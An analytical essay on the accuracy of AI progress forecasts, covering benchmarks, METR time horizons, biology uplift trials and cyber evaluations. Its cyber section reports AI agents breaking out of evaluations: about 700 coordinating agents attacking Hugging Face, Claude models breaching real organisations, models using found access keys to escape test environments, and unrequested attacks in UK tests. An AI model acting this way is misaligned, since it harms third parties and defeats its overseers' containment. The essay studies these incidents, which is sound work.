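A single announcement can affect forecasts more than several months of lead time. Before o3, the best FrontierMath score was 2%. OpenAI then reported about 24% for o3, already higher than the median that earlier respondents had predicted for the end of 2025. Later respondents predicted much higher scores, and their median was too high, according to Epoch AI. The survey's overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, partly because the two groups' errors offset each other.

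The reported jump was uncertain because it relied on OpenAI's own measurement of o3, while Epoch AI's tests put the model closer to 18.7%. Epoch AI used its own evaluations to settle the forecasts, so respondents who started from OpenAI's figure were using a more generous measure than Epoch AI's.

### Trend lines and human forecasters

Three benchmarks allow a direct comparison between the trend fit and the survey. The trend fit was one point closer on SWE-bench Verified and four points closer on Cybench. The survey was far closer on RE-Bench, with an error of 0.03 compared with 0.40 for the trend fit.

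The two methods used different information. Pimpale and colleagues published after the survey closed, but the survey's respondents had a better starting point for RE-Bench. The organisers told them that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 0.61 when testers gave it 128 attempts at each task and kept the best score. That was already close to what the trend fit predicted for a year later. Because the comparison covers only three benchmarks and the inputs were so different, it doesn't show which method is better.

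People often forecast by extrapolating trends, so human forecasts and trend extrapolation overlap. For example, Cotra predicted a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of 2026, which was almost exactly the trend. The best score when she wrote was 154, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year.

Respondents' broader beliefs about AI made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did. Those who expected them later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three AI Futures Project staff members who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did particularly well on Cybench, where expecting fast progress helped, but some lost points by predicting scores that were too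 high on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench.

The expert panel seems to have expected slower growth than the trend. When its survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in that time implies one doubling every 216 days. METR's doubling times for the 50% horizon would give 3.7 hours at the rate since 2019, 5.8 at the rate since 2023 and 10.9 at the rate since 2024. (METR finds similar trends for the two horizons.)

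On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for December and was less than half an hour below the other two groups' medians.

### Why Cotra withdrew her forecast

Cotra started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. At the long-run growth rate, the best model's horizon would be a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles.

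Anthropic released Opus 4.6 three weeks later, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. This didn't contradict Cotra's forecast, which was for December, but Opus 4.6 already accounted for 1.3 of the 2.3 doublings needed to go from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours. In a second post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

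Her two forecasts differ mostly because they extrapolate from different past periods. The table below applies METR's January 2026 doubling times to Opus 4.5's horizon.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | since 2019 | 20 h |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 40 h |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 110 h |

The slowest rate gives roughly Cotra's initial figure, and the fastest gives roughly her final one. METR published these doubling times two weeks after her first forecast, but she already knew that recent growth might be faster.

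According to the press report, recent models can do tasks of about a working week on METR's November suite, which would put the best horizon near 40 hours. If so, her first median was too low, and her second guess looks too high with about six weeks of the year left. She may have overreacted to one strong model, much as survey respondents did to o3. A developer can be right to react this way if preparing too late is worse than preparing too early, but the revised forecast isn't necessarily more accurate.

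If the success curve has the same slope as Opus 4.6's, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about four hours. That would also suggest that the expert panel's forecast was only slightly low.

Kinniment and colleagues based their November results on a new set of tasks, so nobody can settle either forecast unambiguously. Cotra expected this, writing in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours and that these would change the mix of tasks somewhat. Whoever scores the forecasts in January 2027 will have to decide how much weight to give results from the new tasks.

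Measuring errors in doublings also assumes that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The reanalysis found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30, while outside that range difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast that was wrong by one doubling at ten minutes misjudged ability by less than a forecast that was wrong by one doubling at five hours.

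### How many independent tests there are

Ten rows of the main table have results, but some share a result, so there are only seven separate outcomes. Nearly all of these come from a few companies' models in a single year. If developers made unusually fast progress that year, scores would rise on every benchmark at once.

When n errors all have the same correlation ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as this many independent errors:

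n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the survey's five benchmarks would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Having 421 respondents doesn't solve this problem, because they all predicted the same five scores. They also read the same background material, including an outdated Cybench baseline.

Counting periods of AI progress makes more sense than counting forecasts, and the record covers three periods. From 2022 to mid-2025, both groups in the tournament expected too little progress. In 2025, the errors were mixed. For 2026, the time horizon forecasts from the start of the year look too low so far. This is some evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate progress, but three overlapping periods are too few to estimate the size of the bias. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest have run another survey for 2026, which will add a result for that year but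 not a fourth period.

### How much the forecasts were worth

The survey's average error on the four 2025 benchmarks scored in percentages was 10 points. Predicting no change from the scores available at the start would have given an average error of 40 points, or 30 using o3's scores. Between 70% and 87% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result, depending on the benchmark. At the end of 2024 many people were asking whether AI progress was about to stall, and the respondents correctly predicted that it would not.

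The forecasters' largest miss was on a hacking test, the kind of test developers use to look for dangerous capabilities. They also did worse on some questions about the effects of AI outside benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Recent assessments of *AI 2027* depend heavily on what the forecaster measures. In early 2026, its creators thought that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario, which they called "very unexpected" (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They wrote the post quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration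 either.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data on how OpenAI uses AI internally and reached the opposite conclusion. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implies. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, while METR's study covered only Anthropic. The two assessments also measure different things, so both could be right.

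The AI Futures Project has become less willing to rely on time horizons. In April, two of its forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5, and they still considered the trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate programming (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, they described "huge weaknesses" in that approach, because nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate programming (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

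Hardly any of these forecasters tried to predict when a test would stop setting an upper limit on a model's capability. Cotra came closest, with an 80th-percentile forecast for the end of 2026 of a time horizon too long for METR to bound accurately, which implies a probability of about 20%. By February 2026, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was too wide to set a useful upper limit.

Three months earlier, METR had used a forecast to make a safety judgement in its review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It resampled its data to get a range of growth rates for OpenAI's models and a range of starting time horizons. It took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections as its worst case, which was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that models at that level would still be too weak to automate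 AI research or to survive independently of humans. It therefore judged the risk from OpenAI's models over the next six months to be very low unless the trend broke. METR noted that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

METR's forecast may have been right about OpenAI, since GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in June was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures. But Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had almost reached the forecast's worst case by February, and the upper limit on its horizon was 66 hours, more than three times the 20 hours METR had considered safe. A developer who relied on the forecast could have correctly predicted April's best estimate and still had no test that ruled out a horizon above 20 hours.

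## How test results relate to real hazards

METR's six-month forecast for OpenAI's models combined a projected time horizon with a judgement about how dangerous a model with that horizon could be. Later results could check the projection, but no time horizon can check the judgement. Every forecast of a hazard includes a step like this, because the forecaster has to get from a date to a test score, from the score to what people or AI agents can do in practice, and from that ability to actual harm. In simplified form:

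Risk in a given year = sum of P(score) × P(ability | score) × P(harm | ability)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over all the scores and abilities possible that year. New models soon show whether a forecast of scores was right. Experiments with people can show what a score means for ability, but they are slow and expensive. The last factor is almost impossible to test because harm on the scale that worries developers is so rare.

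Two wrong factors can still produce a sensible estimate of risk if the errors go in opposite directions. In biology, forecasters predicted that models would reach high test scores years later than they did, but they also overestimated how well novices would do with those models. Correcting only the error about scores would have made the forecast of the hazard worse.

### Virology scores came years early

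The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. They also estimated how this probability would change if AI models achieved particular test results by early 2026. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

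A test from the non-profit SecureBio has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on parts of it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Most respondents thought no model would match the top team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey, so the typical forecast was more than five years too late. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models had probably also reached another listed result, which involved long written answers about biological threats.

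Part of this error was about how models already compared with virologists. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers measured virologists' performance only after they had seen the forecasts. Respondents therefore had to guess the current gap as well as how fast models would improve. Any developer that defines a threshold by human performance has the same problem until someone measures that performance.

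The experts' two risk estimates are consistent only if they thought an early result was unlikely. Suppose an expert gave a probability p to a model matching the team by early 2026. That scenario alone contributes p × 1.5% to the risk, which can't be more than the overall 0.3%, so p can be at most 20%. (The published figures are medians over many people, so this limit is approximate.)

The experts should not necessarily have raised their estimate to 1.5% once they knew about o3, because that figure probably reflects more than the effect of one ability. To someone who expected the result after 2030, seeing it by early 2026 would also suggest that AI in general was advancing much faster than expected, and that other dangerous abilities might come with it. But if the test was simply easier for models than people had assumed, the result is weaker evidence of those other abilities.

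In a later survey, the median estimate for nearly the same event was again 0.3%, although o3 had already matched the virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The Institute organised it after August 2025 with a different group of forecasters, mainly to predict the outcome of a laboratory experiment.

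### What novices did in the laboratory

The experiment was the 153-person trial that CSIS cites. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

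Participants in both groups had access to an equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and a four-hour introduction to using AI models. They had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks. Three of these were the core steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

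Before the results were available, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecast for the internet group may have been about right. If the true success rate was 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time, so the low result could be due to chance. Chance can't plausibly explain the low result in the group with models, because if the true rate was 27%, the probability of four or fewer of 77 people succeeding would be less than one in a million.

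The forecasters were less clearly wrong about the relative benefit of the models. They expected the models to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, a ratio of 2.25. The trial found a ratio of 0.79, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2.25. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

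The researchers combined the data from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that the models helped at all at 86%. A modest benefit fits the data best, and a benefit much above 2.6-fold looks unlikely.

The results for individual tasks point the same way. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports success rates of 69% with models and 55% without for growing cells, and 18% and 12% for producing the virus. For assembling DNA, the group with models did slightly worse, at 16% against 18%. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models did better on 21. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because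 anyone who reaches a late step must have completed the earlier ones.

The trial can also serve as a rule-out test. Four of 77 people succeeded, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 11.5%. A developer that set its threshold at 20% of novices completing the core tasks could have used this result to rule out having reached it. The limit applies only to models from mid-2025, similar people and eight weeks of work.

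### Whether the trial refutes the tests

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on written and computer-based biology tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert results. The study was small, with ten people doing most of the written tests and 47 doing the longer programming tasks.

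The two studies used largely the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The difference between 4.16 and 1.42 therefore can't come mainly from old models in the laboratory trial. (Accuracy on questions and completion of tasks are different measures, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable.)

One explanation is that people learn laboratory skills by watching and practising. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, relays a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

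Novices may also fail to get a model's best performance. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often did better than novices using them. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times, though some of that gap may come from comparing newer models with older ones. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. However, people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

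The trial's own records provide the best evidence that it is merely out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on the DNA task, which begins with a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. Among participants with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

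Among those with a workable plan, 41% succeeded at the hands-on work, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. Models had often given wrong advice at the planning step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better.

If all 60 people had received a correct plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. If the number completing all three core tasks had also doubled, the success rate would have been about 10%, still far below the 27% that forecasters expected. These estimates are probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may have been more skilled than the rest. Wrong advice on this task therefore explains some of the forecast error but probably not most of it.

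Earlier null results have not lasted, though. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a 45-participant experiment by the research organisation RAND, in which teams with a model did not write significantly better attack plans than teams with only the internet. By mid-2025, models had a large effect on the written tasks that Zhang and colleagues used. The tasks were different, so this isn't a direct comparison over time, but it is a reason to treat the laboratory result as valid for only a short time too.

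People inferred from the virology test that a model which troubleshoots better than virologists will make most novices competent in a laboratory. The trial refutes that inference, but the test may still be useful for ruling out danger, because a low score can show that a model is harmless even if many harmless models score high.

Forecasters now expect slow progress in the laboratory. After seeing the results, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of the group with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Forecasters may have adjusted their predictions too far toward a single noisy result, much as others did after o3 and Opus 4.6. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that a repeat trial could find a larger effect.

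Developers still have to make decisions without such a repeat. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the developer Reflection in November, describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. The trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection writes that, given the small sample and one large outlier, it can "only conclude" that neither model gives novices material help. A sample that small and noisy supports the weaker conclusion that the trial detected no help. Reflection is also in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

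### From ability to harm

Even a novice who could make a virus would still have to take further steps to cause an epidemic. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers. She adds that the risk of the whole pathway is very hard to test, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it.

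Forecasters seem to agree that these barriers would keep much of any increase in ability from raising the risk. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine that a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without. The median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. A fivefold increase in success therefore slightly more than doubled the estimated risk, and a tenfold increase roughly quadrupled it.

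The actual trial lowered the median risk estimate only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged.

Forecasters disagreed most about the risk itself. In the first round, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. By comparison, an AI matching the virologists raised the median expert's estimate fivefold in the earlier study. Even a perfect forecast of test scores would leave most of this disagreement unresolved. The range narrowed substantially in the second round, but by then forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial results, and people can converge without becoming more accurate.

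The historical record will not settle the question soon either. Suppose one person puts the annual risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under the first estimate and 98.5% under the second, so it hardly favors either. The evidence would favor the lower estimate by 20 to 1 only after almost 250 such years in a row. A single epidemic would favor the higher estimate by 5 to 1, but only if investigators could establish that people had caused it.

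Researchers can at least make the assumptions explicit. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from GovAI, combines historical cases, expert judgement and base rates from similar events. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also gives significant help with planning an attack. This raises the estimated annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.1% to 0.6%.

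The report equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly two million deaths per epidemic. Reviewers arrived at similar median figures, but all the forecasts were very uncertain. The estimate also depends heavily on the ten-point assumption, and the laboratory trial found no detectable increase on a simpler set of tasks.

Average success among novices may be the wrong measure for estimating risk. It takes only one capable attacker to start an epidemic, and that person might be far more persistent than a typical volunteer or already have some training. Active Site suggests extending its method to people with more experience, such as PhD students.

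Safeguards and laws also affect the risk without changing any test score. In the 2025 survey, the median expert estimated an annual risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against attempts to bypass refusals and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings

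Respondents to the AI Digest survey, whose benchmark forecasts were mostly fairly accurate, also forecast OpenAI's assessments of danger. Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would raise each rating by the end of 2025.

| Risk area | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
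| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | raised |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | raised |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | raised |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. The three forecasts whose outcomes are known score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge skill, but the respondents did not show the accuracy here that they showed on benchmarks.

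Epoch AI thinks the biology forecast was low mainly because respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts. Many focused on the other way to reach the high level, helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, and thought this would be hard. Some may also have expected OpenAI to avoid announcing a higher risk.

However, the higher rating is weak evidence that respondents underestimated how much the models help. The best direct measurement from that year, the laboratory trial, found no significant benefit to novices. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training. A rating can therefore rise because a test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, whether or not the model has it.

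A developer's rating is a poor measure of hazard for other reasons too. The company writes the definitions and can change them, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion in April 2025. It also chooses the tests, and it must add safeguards if the rating is higher. The rating describes what a model could do without those safeguards. If they work, a model rated high may pose less risk to the public than an unprotected model rated medium.

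A forecast of the rating is still useful to someone who needs to know when a developer will have to add safeguards. Forecasting the rating requires predicting both the test results and how the developer will interpret them, and the survey's respondents had far less data on interpretation than on results.

### Simulated networks and real intrusions

In cybersecurity, an AI agent can carry out an attack itself instead of guiding a novice through it, so tests can come closer to the real activity. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (UK AI Security Institute, April 2026) reports results from a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

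Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in three of ten. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six on the corporate attack could be chance, since two versions with the same ability would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favor nearly one time in five. The industrial results are stronger evidence that the newer version had improved.

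The simulations were easier to attack than many real targets. They had no active defenders, the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and the testers gave the models initial access to the network. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

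Outside observers were also unsure what the tests meant. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence because sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated those capabilities. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, co-founder of the security testing company Armadin, as saying testers were "very far away from measuring" whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

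AI agents did break into real organisations that summer. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes the episode. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

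On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The April simulation results were fair warning that agents could carry out multi-step intrusions against at least some real systems. But they barely count as a forecast, because Anthropic's faulty evaluations also dated back to April. For about three months, the public record of what AI agents had done to real networks lacked some of the most relevant events.

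In the institute's simulations, testers directed Mythos Preview at a target and counted the steps it completed. They did not measure whether agents would attack something without being asked. The agents in July left their evaluation targets, and hundreds of them worked together. Slater had described something closer to this when he told Axios that models were trying to escape their test environments using whatever access keys they could find.

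So the danger came from a source that the usual reasoning leaves out. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the scores and when models would be able to help criminals, and still not have expected the first major incidents to come from the developers' own tests. Predicting those incidents would also have required knowing how often agents go beyond their instructions and how well developers contain them.

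The incidents also provide little evidence of how often such attacks succeed. Companies disclosed breaches, but nobody has published a count of the times agents had a similar opportunity and did nothing, or tried and failed. The incidents don't establish how models would perform against a well-defended network either. The AI Security Institute plans to add active defences to its simulations, which should help answer that.

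UK government tests have also begun to measure unrequested attacks. In a full simulation, an early version of GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. If 1,200 agents each had a 6.3% chance of doing this, about 76 would be expected to attack such targets.

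## Steady trends, faster trends and sudden jumps

GPT-6 Astra made unrequested attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK tests. This could be ordinary variation between models, the start of faster growth, a one-off jump, or partly a difference in how the testers ran the two models. Two results aren't enough to tell which, and each explanation implies a different score for the next model.

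Forecasters can measure how far each new model is above a trend line, in doublings for a time horizon or in points for an index. How that gap changes with later models depends on whether the trend is steady, has become faster or has jumped.

| Explanation | Gap for later models | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Returns to about zero | Repeat the test and look at other tests |
| Faster growth | Keeps widening | Wait for several later models |
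| One-off jump | Stays about the same | Wait for several later models |
| Changed instrument | Depends on the change | Run older models through the new setup |

Suppose a model is one doubling above the trend line five months after a possible change. If models another five months later are back on the line, the first result was probably noise. If they are still one doubling above it, there was probably a jump, and if they are two doublings above it, growth is probably faster. A change in how capability is measured can produce exactly the same pattern as a jump, so waiting for later models does not distinguish the two.

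### One model with two scores

Changing how a model is tested can change its score as much as months of progress do. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% the same day with one that used OpenAI's features.

A chart that joined the best score at the benchmark's launch, 0.5%, to 99.9% would make the whole 99-point rise look like the result of six months of model development, although 37 of those points came from changing the harness. The harness's effect looks even larger in odds, which a sigmoid forecast extrapolates. With the standard harness, the odds corresponding to the score rose about 330-fold in six months. Changing the harness multiplied them by almost 600. Odds are very sensitive to small changes in score near 100%, though, and if the final score had been 99% instead of 99.9%, changing the harness would have multiplied them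 by about 60.

The foundation treats scores from the standard harness as the like-for-like comparison, and a forecaster estimating growth should use them too. For a rule-out test, the higher score is more relevant because an attacker can also use a better harness.

### Evidence that growth sped up

METR's estimated doubling time is about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which is consistent with growth having sped up. The periods overlap, so the 196-day estimate includes the fast recent models, and comparing it with the later estimates probably understates the change. But the estimate since 2024 uses the fewest models, so one or two of them could distort it more easily than the others.

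METR's switch to a new task suite explains only part of the speedup. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so recent growth was 1.8 times the long-run rate, compared with 2.2 times on the new suite.

The choice of tasks can still make a trend look like a jump. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, long enough for the time horizon to double 0.4 times at METR's slowest rate or 0.8 times at its fastest. On all tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon was 1.2 to 1.5 doublings longer, depending on how much METR's March correction lowered Opus 4.5's. On private tasks alone, the difference was only about 0.4 to 0.8 doublings, assuming that removing the public tasks barely changes Opus 4.5's time horizon, as METR found for most models. The rest of the difference comes from a few public tasks that Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 always completed, such as one about training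 a small chat model.

The 80% time horizon offers another check. Readers of the blog post *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was roughly on trend, although its 50% horizon was far above trend. The two horizons had previously risen together. When only the 50% horizon jumps, the fitted curve may have become shallower because the suite has too few long tasks, so part of the jump may be a measurement artifact.

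Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar change on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 90% faster. Epoch AI estimated these rates by taking the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitting two straight lines that had to meet at a break date. It tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one with the smallest squared errors.

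Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard measures that penalize extra parameters. Two lines scored better on both. The stricter measure implied odds of 5.7 to 1 that growth had changed, enough to move someone from 50% to 85% confidence. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines scored better on that measure about 80% of the time. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

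That is good evidence of some acceleration, but the odds are probably a little too high. Searching thousands of dates gives many chances to find a break in noisy data, yet the penalty counts the date as a single parameter. Epoch AI also did not test whether growth had sped up gradually. For METR's time horizons, it reports a smaller and later acceleration, of 40% in October 2024.

The agreement between Epoch AI and METR may also be weaker evidence than it seems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models of their time, so a shared measurement artefact could explain the acceleration in both measures.

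Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures. It found strong evidence in the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index, but none in an index based on WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration there. Still, the three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the result may not carry over to laboratory advice or other work that is hard to grade.

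More frequent model releases can make progress look faster, so Epoch AI also repeated its analysis with values interpolated for each day between releases. It reached much the same conclusions.

Progress on hacking tests has sped up too. The UK AI Security Institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7, and two later models exceeded the faster trend. These results matter more for dangerous capabilities than another mathematics score would. But the two models could reflect either a jump or a steeper trend, so they are not enough to justify a third doubling time.

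### A jump, a faster trend or both

In its 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight types of curve by fitting each to earlier data and checking its predictions for later models. For the three measures that accelerated, the best predictions overall came from fitting two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so the trend both jumped and steepened. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The two-line method also relied on hindsight, because it required knowing that reasoning models should be fitted separately.

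Trend lines that Epoch AI updated in September 2026 give an estimate of the jump's size. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at about 132.6. That 4.7-point gap equals almost nine months of progress at the older rate of about six points a year. The record has since risen by about 14 points a year.

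These lines may also help explain why the faster trend seems to start before the first reasoning model was released. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start around February or March 2024, at least half a year before that release. Epoch AI's two lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. A method that forces the lines to meet cannot show a jump in September, when the model was released, so it has to start the faster line months earlier. That can't be the full explanation, because several models without built-in reasoning are also on the faster trend.

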